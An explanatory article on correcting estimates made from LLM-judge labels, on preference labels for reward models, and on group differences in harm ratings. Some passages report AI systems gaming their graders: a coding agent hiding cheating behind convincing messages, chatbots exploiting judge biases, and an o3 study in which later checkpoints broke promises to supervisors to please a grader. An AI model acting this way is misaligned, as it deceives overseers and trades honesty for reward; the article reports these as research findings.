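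Choosing the weight and calculating the estimate from the same labels also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues analyse a standard remedy, which is to split the human labels in half, choose the weight on one half and calculate the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Splitting the labels raises the required correlation to 0.06 with 500 labels and 0.35 with 20.

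### Sensitivity and specificity

An older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, describes the model by two rates. Sensitivity (recall under another name) is the share of harmful replies that the model flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. It reverses the relation between true and measured rates that Gupta and Joshi give:

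$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the version of the example with 24 differences, the model flags 43 of the 45 harmful replies in the sample and passes 433 of the 455 safe ones. Its sensitivity is 95.6% and its specificity is 95.2%, so correcting the measured rate of 12% gives 7.9%.

Both rates are themselves estimates, and the confidence interval has to allow for that. Let $J$ be sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator above. With $q_1$ for sensitivity, $q_0$ for specificity, $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the numbers of harmful and safe replies that people labelled, $p$ for the measured rate and $\theta$ for the corrected one,

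$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right].$$

An analyst who treated the two rates as exact would keep only the first term in the brackets and report a standard error of 0.4 points, while the full formula gives 1.1. A small $J$ inflates every term. With 60 differences, the model catches only 25 of the 45 harmful replies, $J$ falls to 0.47, and the standard error rises to 2.9.

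| Method | Estimate (standard error) with 60 differences | Estimate (standard error) with 24 differences |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 9.0% (1.3) | 9.0% (1.3) |
| Subtracting the average error | 8.0% (1.6) | 8.0% (1.0) |
| Tuned weight | 8.7% (1.2) | 8.3% (0.8) |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 6.9% (2.9) | 7.9% (1.1) |

All four methods start from people's 9% and adjust it for the gap between the model's 13% and 12%. They differ only in the weight they give that gap. Correcting by sensitivity and specificity gives it a weight of $1/J$, which is above 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. This correction therefore magnifies a gap that may be due to chance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this correction is always less precise than subtracting the average error.

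The correction by sensitivity and specificity works even when the human-labelled set has a different share of harmful replies from the full data. If half the replies in the human-labelled set were harmful, a judge with the rates above would flag 50.2% of them all, an average error of 0.2 points. Subtracting that error from the measured 12% would give 11.8%, while the correction by sensitivity and specificity would still give 7.9%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations where the two sets had different true rates.

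The team can also choose how many safe and how many harmful replies to label. If the judge is about equally good at both and flags 12% of replies, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of about seven safe replies to every harmful one, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms.

The correction still requires an accurate judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies has to be right at least 85% of the time to improve on human labels alone, even in the best case, where half the replies are harmful. If 9% are harmful, it has to be right about 93% of the time. They estimated these accuracy rates for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat an equal number of human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another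 benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

#### Testing against a safety limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate the judge's labels would give if the true rate were exactly at the limit. It then lowers this converted limit to allow for chance, including uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

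Suppose the limit is 10% harmful replies and the developer uses the weaker judge, with 60 differences. If 10% of replies were harmful, this judge would flag about 13.5%. Allowing only for chance in the 10,000 machine labels lowers the pass mark to 12.9%, so the observed 12% would pass. Also allowing for chance in the estimated error rates lowers the pass mark to 11.1%, so 12% fails, and a developer who skipped this step would declare the chatbot safe without enough evidence.

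Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers to unsafe prompts. It kept false approvals near the intended 5%. Methods based on prediction-powered inference usually approved safe models more often, but none did as well as a test given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same human labels to choose a judge and then to run the test.

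#### Borrowed error rates

When a team compares several models, measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model and reusing them for the others can make the estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected. In the earlier example of two coding agents, the judge's labels gave a cheating rate of 3.9% for the second agent instead of 6%, because its convincing messages hid half of its cheating. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates gives about −1.2%, which the team would in practice report as zero, even though the second agent cheats more than the first.

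In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that when Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, $J$ was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, barely better than guessing, for answers from Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that applied the same error rates to Qwen and Gemma ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This requires some of the human labels that sharing error rates was meant to save.

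### Regressions and known sampling probabilities

If a researcher wants to know whether opposition politicians are more hostile than members of the government, correcting the overall average doesn't help, because the model may make different mistakes on each group. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulates this problem with machine labels that are 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals for the regression contained the true value only 40% of the time.

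Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected number and runs the regression on those. People label a random subset of the texts. A statistical model then learns from that subset to predict the human label, $\hat g_i$, from the machine label and anything else known about the text. The corrected number for text $i$ is

$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i),$$

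where $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text would be chosen for human labelling. The prediction for each text comes from a model trained on other texts, so that it can't simply have memorised the answer.

Suppose people would label a post not hostile ($y_i = 0$), but the model's prediction is 0.8. The post has a one-in-twenty chance of going to a human annotator. Its corrected number is 0.8 if nobody labels it and 0.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.8) = −15.2 if somebody does. The expected value is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−15.2) = 0, which is the human label. The corrected number equals the human label on average for every post, however bad the prediction is, so errors that differ between opposition and government no longer bias the coefficient in a large sample.

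The cancellation works only if the researcher knows $\pi_i$. If the post really had a one-in-ten chance and the researcher assumed one in twenty, its average would be −0.8 instead of 0. Every post must also have some chance of selection, because otherwise nobody could discover the model's errors on the excluded posts. Labels left over from an earlier project usually fail these requirements, as do labels from annotators who picked which posts to read. A researcher who has all the texts at the start can easily meet them, and may sample some groups more heavily as long as they record the probabilities. Fang and colleagues list an R package, dsl, that makes this kind of correction.

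Egami and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress to study which legislators propose bills about the economy. GPT-3's labels were 68% accurate when half of the bills were about the economy. Typical errors in the corrected estimates were 14% smaller than in estimates from the human labels alone, and 31% smaller when GPT-3's prompt included five examples.

They also estimated how common various labels were in 17 other datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On misinformation, where the language model was 78% accurate, its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points and its confidence interval almost never contained the true rate. Correction removed the bias and brought the typical error to 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with correction and 5.0 with human labels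 alone. Correction prevents a poor model from biasing the estimate, but in that case the model's labels added almost nothing to the human ones. Such small gains in precision help explain why the corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested still missed many real differences.

### Choosing which items people label

Random sampling spends many human labels on items the model gets right. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, send people more of the items on which the model is likely to be wrong. The model labels each text and then states how likely its label is to be correct. As human labels come in, a second model learns how the stated confidence relates to actual errors, and the chance of selecting a text rises with its predicted error. For a mean over $n$ texts, the estimate is

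$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\lambda\hat y_i + (y_i - \lambda\hat y_i)\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\right).$$

Dividing by $\pi_i$ prevents the extra attention to hard texts from biasing the result, and $\lambda$ is the tuned weight from before.

Gligorić and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on five estimates about politeness, views on global warming and political bias in news. With 500 human labels, the method was as precise as human labelling alone would have been with 30% to 319% more labels. By the same measure, results from random selection without a tuned weight ranged from a loss of 17% to a gain of 61%. The two approaches differ in both the weight and the choice of texts, so part of the improvement may come from the weight.

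On global warming, the subject where GPT-4o agreed with people most closely, its labels alone put the relationship under study in the wrong direction.

The method works least well when the model is confident but wrong. If a mislabelled text had a 1% chance of being selected for human labelling, its correction counts 100 times, so a few such texts can change the estimate substantially. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen probabilities can make the result less precise than human labelling of randomly chosen texts. A project can limit this risk by giving every text a minimum chance of selection, such as a fifth of the average.

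Teams that label in batches may also want to stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when the stopping point depends on the data. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals for a mean that remain valid in this case.

### What correction leaves unrepaired

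None of these methods identifies which labels are wrong. In the example with 60 differences, the project can report a rate of 8% or 9% with a valid margin of error, but its 10,000 machine labels still include about 800 false alarms and 400 misses. A reward model trained on them would learn from all 1,200 mistakes. The corrected values in design-based supervised learning can't replace these labels, because a value of −15.2 is not useful for judging a single post. Egami and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that need a label for each document. Developers can build a similar correction into the average loss that training minimises, but the dataset itself stays the same.

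The annotators' mistakes also carry over into the corrected estimate. Suppose the 22 "false alarms" in the better version of the example were harmful replies that hurried annotators overlooked. The model's original 12% would then have been close to the truth, and the correction would have introduced the error. The confidence interval would not reflect this error, because it measures only sampling uncertainty.

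Many projects give little attention to the human sample. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of published studies, found five papers that reported no measure of agreement for their human labels, and some extremely small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. With 50 labels and a rate of 9%, the human estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points even if every label is correct.

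Random errors by annotators inflate the measured rate of a rare label, just as a judge's random errors do. If each annotator mislabels 5% of replies at random, a true rate of 4.4% will appear as 9%, and a correction based on those labels will move the estimate toward 9%. The majority label of three such annotators would be wrong on only 0.7% of replies, and the measured rate would be about 5.1%. A project with a fixed budget may therefore do better to have three people label each of 500 replies than to have one person label each of 1,500.

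## Preference labels

Correcting an estimated rate does not change the individual labels. This matters most for preference labels because developers use them mainly to train reward models.

### How people and models make preference labels

Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues note, but some projects ask annotators for more than a choice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such datasets. For MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between two answers' ratings gives the preference.

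Language models began supplying these labels in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues developed at Anthropic. A model used written principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful, while people judged which was more helpful. The reward model learned from both sets of labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes the method as the first use of reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

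Later comparisons with human labels showed that a model's agreement with people could depend heavily on how it was asked. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested several models against human preferences about summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given both answers and chose one, it agreed with people on 73% of the summary pairs, 68% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the harmlessness pairs. When it scored each answer separately and the higher score counted as its choice, agreement rose to 79%, 74% and 82%. The earlier Llama 3 has no harmlessness figure because its safety training led it to give too many invalid responses.

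The lower figures average the judge's choices over both orders of the answers, since judges often favour one position. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 50%. One that chose by position on half of the pairs and chose correctly on 80% of the rest would score 65%.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known judge prompt that tells the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Such instructions may not work, just as telling models to ignore party names did not remove the bias that Vallejo Vera and Driggers found. Randomizing the order of the answers is safer, because a judge's bias toward the first answer is then unrelated to the answers' content and only adds noise to the reward model's training data. Shuffling does not address a bias toward long answers, because it does not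 change their length.

Several well-known open models, including Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, have learned from model-generated preferences (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026, *ActiveUltraFeedback*). In one common recipe, UltraFeedback, a judge model scores four answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one in a pair with one of the other three. Olmo 3's developers used a method that needs no judge. It pairs answers from a large and a small model of the same family and assumes that the large model's answer is better.

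Melikidze and colleagues' method collects answers from 30 models, predicts how good each one is, and asks a judge to compare two that probably differ a lot in quality. Models trained on the results matched or beat those from earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the data. This is good evidence that machine labels can be useful for training, but it provides little information about close comparisons, because the method favours pairs that should be easy to tell apart.

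### How far people agree

People often disagree about which answer is better. Omar and colleagues included five sets of preferences in their experiments with AltRA-Test, which replaces one of three human labels with a model's and measures the change in alpha.

| Preferences between | Human alpha | Alpha with a model's label swapped in, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
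| Images (T2I-DPO) | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Images (Vibe-Arena) | 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Videos | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| Synthetic speech | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.02 |

If annotators had only two options and chose each equally often, an alpha of 0.28 would mean that two annotators agree on 64% of pairs, and an alpha of 0.04 would mean they agree on 52%, compared with 50% by chance.

On chatbot answers, the best model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Replacing one of the three human annotators with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33. The new figure still includes agreement between the two remaining people, so it implies an alpha of about 0.36 between the model and a person. With Llama 3.1 8B as the replacement, alpha fell to 0.12, which implies only about 0.04 between the model and a person, so a developer would learn almost nothing about what people prefer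 from its labels.

The scores for images, video and speech are much less informative because all four datasets have a human alpha below the test's recommended minimum of 0.2. Even a model that passed the test might be reproducing noise.

### Why preferences diverge

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators chose different answers, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The disagreements that remained made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely reasons for each disagreement, sometimes more than one.

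| Likely reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| One answer refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

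When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and neither length is wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' errors. But they inferred the reasons by reading the pairs of answers, which can't show whether an annotator would make the same choice next week. The last row also matters, because missing a factual mistake is an error rather than a matter of taste.

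Reward models barely distinguish pairs of answers that annotators disagree on from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's ratings, and its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The researchers also tried using small score differences to detect disagreement. For every standard reward model they tested, including two large published ones, this worked slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help.

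A model judge also often picked a winner when human annotators disagreed, even though it could call a tie. In MultiPref, it picked a winner on 74% of the pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%.

The judge also favored certain kinds of answers on split pairs. When one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it chose the one that recommended professional help 77% of the time and the one that flatly said it couldn't comply 22%. With unclear prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, and answers that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.9. A chatbot trained on this judge's scores would learn to stop asking, even though asking is a reasonable policy.

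### What a consistent judge does to a split question

The usual reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score $r$. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If 60% of people prefer the short answer about necklaces, the gap that fits their labels is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 95% prefer it, the gap is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.

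Suppose instead that a judge labels the pair and picks the short answer every time. Its labels imply that everybody prefers that answer, and no finite reward gap fits them exactly, because widening the gap always makes the reward model match the labels slightly better. In practice, training stops and what the reward model learns from other pairs limits the gap, but this label always pushes it wider, as a human majority label would.

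These gaps then affect what the chatbot writes. Developers typically train it to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version, as Liu and colleagues describe. If $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

$$\frac{\text{new chance of A}}{\text{new chance of B}} = \frac{\text{old chance of A}}{\text{old chance of B}} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\tau}.$$

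Suppose the chatbot originally gave the short and long answers equally often. With $\tau = 1$, it gives the short one 60% of the time if the gap is 0.41 and 95% of the time if the gap is 2.94. With a weaker penalty of $\tau = 0.1$, it gives the short answer 98% of the time even if the gap is only 0.41. Soft labels, which record how people divided, therefore help the reward model represent a split accurately but don't guarantee that the chatbot's answers will reflect it.

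### Reward models that also learn the variance

A reward gap of 0.41 between two answers can mean that people find them almost equally good, or that 60% strongly prefer one and 40% strongly prefer the other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the usual reward model can express either case only by shrinking the gap.

An alternative is to give each answer a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which is large if people's opinions of it vary widely. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

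$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

Simple choices between two answers can't determine the means and standard deviations, because multiplying all of them by ten leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

Fang, Han and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for whether each answer passes a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. The share of people for whom an answer passes threshold $t_k$ is $\Phi((r-t_k)/s)$, so the two shares determine the answer's mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. Suppose "acceptable" starts at 0 and "good" starts at 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If 60% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is about 4, because most people who don't find it good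 find it unacceptable.

On four datasets with split preferences, the method improved both the reward models and the systems trained with them. But the experiments took their threshold labels from other reward models or model judges. A single judge's score for an answer doesn't record how much people differ about it, so the learned variance may partly reflect the judge.

Zhang and colleagues' version relies on annotators saying how strong their preferences are. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie and a difference of at least 1.5 as a significant preference. These fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the scores. The model predicted people's choices about as accurately as the usual kind of model and was better at identifying split pairs. Given one split pair and one agreed pair, it ranked the split pair as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on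 HelpSteer2. A related model that predicts the whole distribution of ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Guessing would give 50%, so these models can help find split pairs but will miss many of them.

### Dividing the work between people and models

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues, who created MultiPref, proposed a way to learn whether to send each item to a person or a model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined human and model labeling on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million to train their main reward models.

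Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a core set of pairs over about nine months. They could use search engines and language models to check facts and code, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Models then labelled many more pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. To test this approach, the researchers relabelled the core set in several ways and measured agreement with the original "gold" labels.

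| Who relabelled the pairs | Pairs with an objective answer | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and models together | 87% | 77% |
| People and models, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Model tools helped people on objective pairs but hardly at all on subjective ones, unless the labelling also drew on similar examples. The comparison favours schemes that combine people and models, because the people who made the gold labels had used the same kinds of tools. If a tool misled those annotators, someone who judged the pair correctly without it would be marked wrong.

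The reward models trained on the labels provide better evidence. One trained only on the starting data averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding pairs that people had judged from the text alone raised the average to 71.4. The average rose to 72.1 when annotators also had model-drafted guidance on what to look for in each pair, and to 74.2 when they had tools as well. Before relabelling, the three batches of pairs had produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart, so the first gain could be chance, but the last is too large to be.

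In a related test, adding pairs that models had checked without human examples raised the average by only 0.1. Better judges might have raised it more. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say they couldn't afford to run the latest reasoning models on the whole dataset, and judges have improved since.

### Training against the labels

During training, a model can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors, as Egashira and colleagues showed with their faulty arithmetic checker. A judge's bias toward longer responses can cause damage more gradually.

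Suppose quality and length are unrelated in a chatbot's ordinary answers, and a judge's score is quality plus half of length, both in standard deviations. This judge picks the better of two answers about 85% of the time, which would look good in most tests of agreement. If the chatbot writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, quality rises by about 1.6 standard deviations and length by 0.8. Selecting on quality alone would have raised quality by 1.8, so the bias does little harm at first. But quality stops rising once an answer is correct and complete, and length can keep growing, so further training adds mostly length.

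RM-Bench tests for style bias with pairs in which the worse answer has the better style. An earlier Skywork reward model chose the right answer in 49% of these pairs, and another, built on a larger model, did so in 42%. Both scores are below the 50% expected by chance. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then trained a new reward model, the same size as the first, on their curated pairs, and it reached 87%. Better labels can evidently remove much of a style bias, although a benchmark covers only the styles its designers thought of.

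If a judge model favours answers written in its own style, a chatbot trained on its labels could come to write in that style too. If the developers also used that judge to measure progress, the scores would rise whether or not the answers had improved. Testing with a different judge helps only if the second one doesn't share the bias.

Human labels contain systematic errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. It also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that training too hard against an imperfect reward model can lower real quality. Replacing the model judge with people would change which errors the chatbot can exploit but would not remove them all.

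Beyond favoring long answers, a model might learn the broader strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

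The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader came to matter much more during training. In a wider set of coding tests, later versions were also more likely to follow the grader's preferences over those of users and company leaders on questions of style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

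The grader in these documents was an automatic code checker, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens with a reward model trained on preferences, but it suggests a reason for caution. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows the grader and one that does what its developers intend behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Tests can therefore distinguish the two only where the labels are wrong.

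Developers need to keep checking the judge while the system trains. People can periodically compare new answers with older ones without seeing the judge's choices. If the judge's scores keep rising while people stop preferring the new answers, the system is probably exploiting an error in the judge, and more labels from the same judge will make the problem worse.

### Which pairs a model may label

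Machine-generated labels are best suited to pairs in which one answer is right, the other is wrong, and the judge can check which is which. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o chose correctly on 60% of the coding pairs, while the reasoning model o3-mini got all of them right at its highest setting. On knowledge questions, o3-mini was right only about two-thirds of the time, so a judge of factual answers needs a search engine or another reliable source. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found models more efficient and reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code, partly because few annotators are experts in every kind of problem.

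A model may label pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. It may also label ordinary text preferences if it passes a replacement test on similar pairs and the project needs only the majority's choice. In both cases, the project should shuffle the order of the answers and check the model's labels on a sample of pairs in which the worse answer is longer or better presented.

People should label pairs when the preference depends on length, format, tone or taste. Each pair needs several annotators, who should be able to call a tie and say how strong their preference is, because a single choice can't distinguish a near-tie from strong disagreement. The exception is when developers have already decided what they want. If they decide that their chatbot should be brief, for example, a model can apply that as a codebook rule. The same is true of when to ask a user for clarification. For images,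 video and speech, machine labels should be used only once people agree with each other well enough to give a model a consistent judgment to reproduce.

Sorting pairs into these groups is itself a labelling task, and models do it imperfectly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had models tag pairs as objective or subjective and rate how controversial they were. People who checked 500 items accepted 87% of the objectivity tags and 91% of the controversy ratings. But about three-quarters of the pairs were objective and about as many had low controversy, so a model that always gave the most common labels would also have done fairly well. A project that uses a model to decide which pairs need human labels should also send people a random sample of the rest.

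## Harm labels

A "harmful" label can record either a breach of policy or how people react to a reply. An annotator could apply it to a chatbot's recommendation of a brand of headphones because the reply breaks the developer's policy on endorsements, even if it hurts no one. The annotator could also apply it to a joke about deaf people that hurts many of them but breaks no written rule.

Röttger and colleagues distinguish between applying a rule and reporting a belief, and what a machine label has to match depends on which one the annotators are doing. Labeling replies against a policy is applying a rule, so the model has to match people who know the policy well, especially on the few replies that break it. If nine in ten crowd workers misread the policy, a model that disagrees with them may be right.

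A model's harm label is in effect a prediction of how a population would answer if asked whether a reply is harmful. Researchers can check that prediction only by asking members of that population.

### How ratings differ between groups

Few datasets have enough ratings to compare groups of people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one that does. Its two samples come from 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the first, 173 raters in the United States and India supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. In the second, DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States all rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of these raters in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations.

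The raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations, such as promoting a brand. A "yes" to any of these counted as a reason to call the conversation unsafe, so the overall label mixes perceived harm with policy. If two groups rate a conversation differently, they may object to different things or interpret the rule on promoting brands differently. The dataset includes the answers to each question, so researchers can check which explanation applies.

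Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latinx raters agreed significantly more than raters of other races on a chance-corrected measure, while white raters agreed most when measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Omar and colleagues calculated alpha for each group and found that it was lowest for white raters, at 0.14, and highest for Latinx raters, at 0.25.

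These results are compatible. Suppose one group calls 85% of conversations safe and has an alpha of 0.14, while another calls 60% safe and has an alpha of 0.25. Two members of the first group would agree 78% of the time, compared with 64% in the second, but chance alone would produce most of the first group's agreement.

In a talk that AIhub (2024) reported, Aroyo said that safety ratings differed by age, gender, race and geography, and that the usual three to five raters per item are far too few to reveal these differences. Latinx raters made up 18% of the DICES-350 pool. If a project drew five raters at random from that pool for each conversation, only about 4% of conversations, or about 12 in 300, would get at least three Latinx raters, the minimum for a group-by-group replacement test.

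Even the full pool of raters is too small to show much about any single conversation. If about half of all raters called a conversation unsafe, the shares among the 22 Latinx raters and the 101 others would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Testing models group by group

In November 2026, Omar and colleagues ran AltRA-Test on DICES-350. The test measures how far alpha falls when a model's label replaces a person's. Four of 11 models, using their best prompts, passed against the whole pool of raters: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model. They then ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma passed in all 13. The other three failed with Latinx raters, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

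Omar and colleagues conclude that pooling had hidden a misalignment with one group. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. All the failures were narrow, and a failure means only that the test could not rule out too large a loss of agreement. With 13 tests per model, a few narrow failures could easily occur by chance.

The small number of raters is another limit. The test resamples conversations and their labels, but it does not account for the chance that another 22 Latinx raters would have answered differently. The smallest group, raters whose education was listed as "other", had seven members.

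Careless raters also complicate the comparison. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Their counts imply that none of the 19 was Latinx. Omar and colleagues kept all 123, so about a fifth of the raters in each of the other racial groups were raters the dataset's creators had rejected. If a fifth of the Latinx raters had answered at random, the group's alpha would have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.16 (0.8² × 0.25), close to the figures for Asian, multiracial and white raters. Carelessness explains at most part of the difference, because Aroyo and colleagues found higher agreement among Latinx raters even after dropping those 19.

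The test is also easier to pass in groups that agree less. With enough conversations, a model could pass with the white raters if its alpha with them was only about 0.01, but it would need about 0.14 with the Latinx raters. Eight of the 13 groups have an alpha below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend for using the test. The three models therefore failed in the group where passing was hardest. Their passes in many of the other groups mean little, and so does Gemma's lack of failures.

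To find out whether models misjudge what Latinx people consider unsafe, researchers would need many more Latinx raters, the same quality checks for every group, and new conversations.

No model passed on Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset in which thousands of people rated how hateful texts were. Low human agreement cannot explain this, because human alpha was 0.53. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, lowering alpha to 0.51 with its best prompt. That loss is within the margin of about 0.05, but 300 items were too few to rule out a loss larger than the margin. Gemma 3 12B, which had passed in every DICES group, lowered alpha to 0.46 at best. Gemini did pass on ConvAbuse, a dataset about abuse in conversations with chatbots, where it raised alpha from 0.72 to 0.75.

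### Judges without a policy

If a project asks a judge whether a reply is "safe" without giving it a policy, the answer depends on the idea of safety the judge acquired in training. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much these ideas differ. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's replies. In 300 cases, the user had asked for advice or a decision in an area such as finance or hiring. In another 56, the request concerned violence, crime, self-harm or political misuse.

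The table gives alpha among the six judges for the English replies, with their raw agreement in brackets.

| Question about the reply | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
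| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

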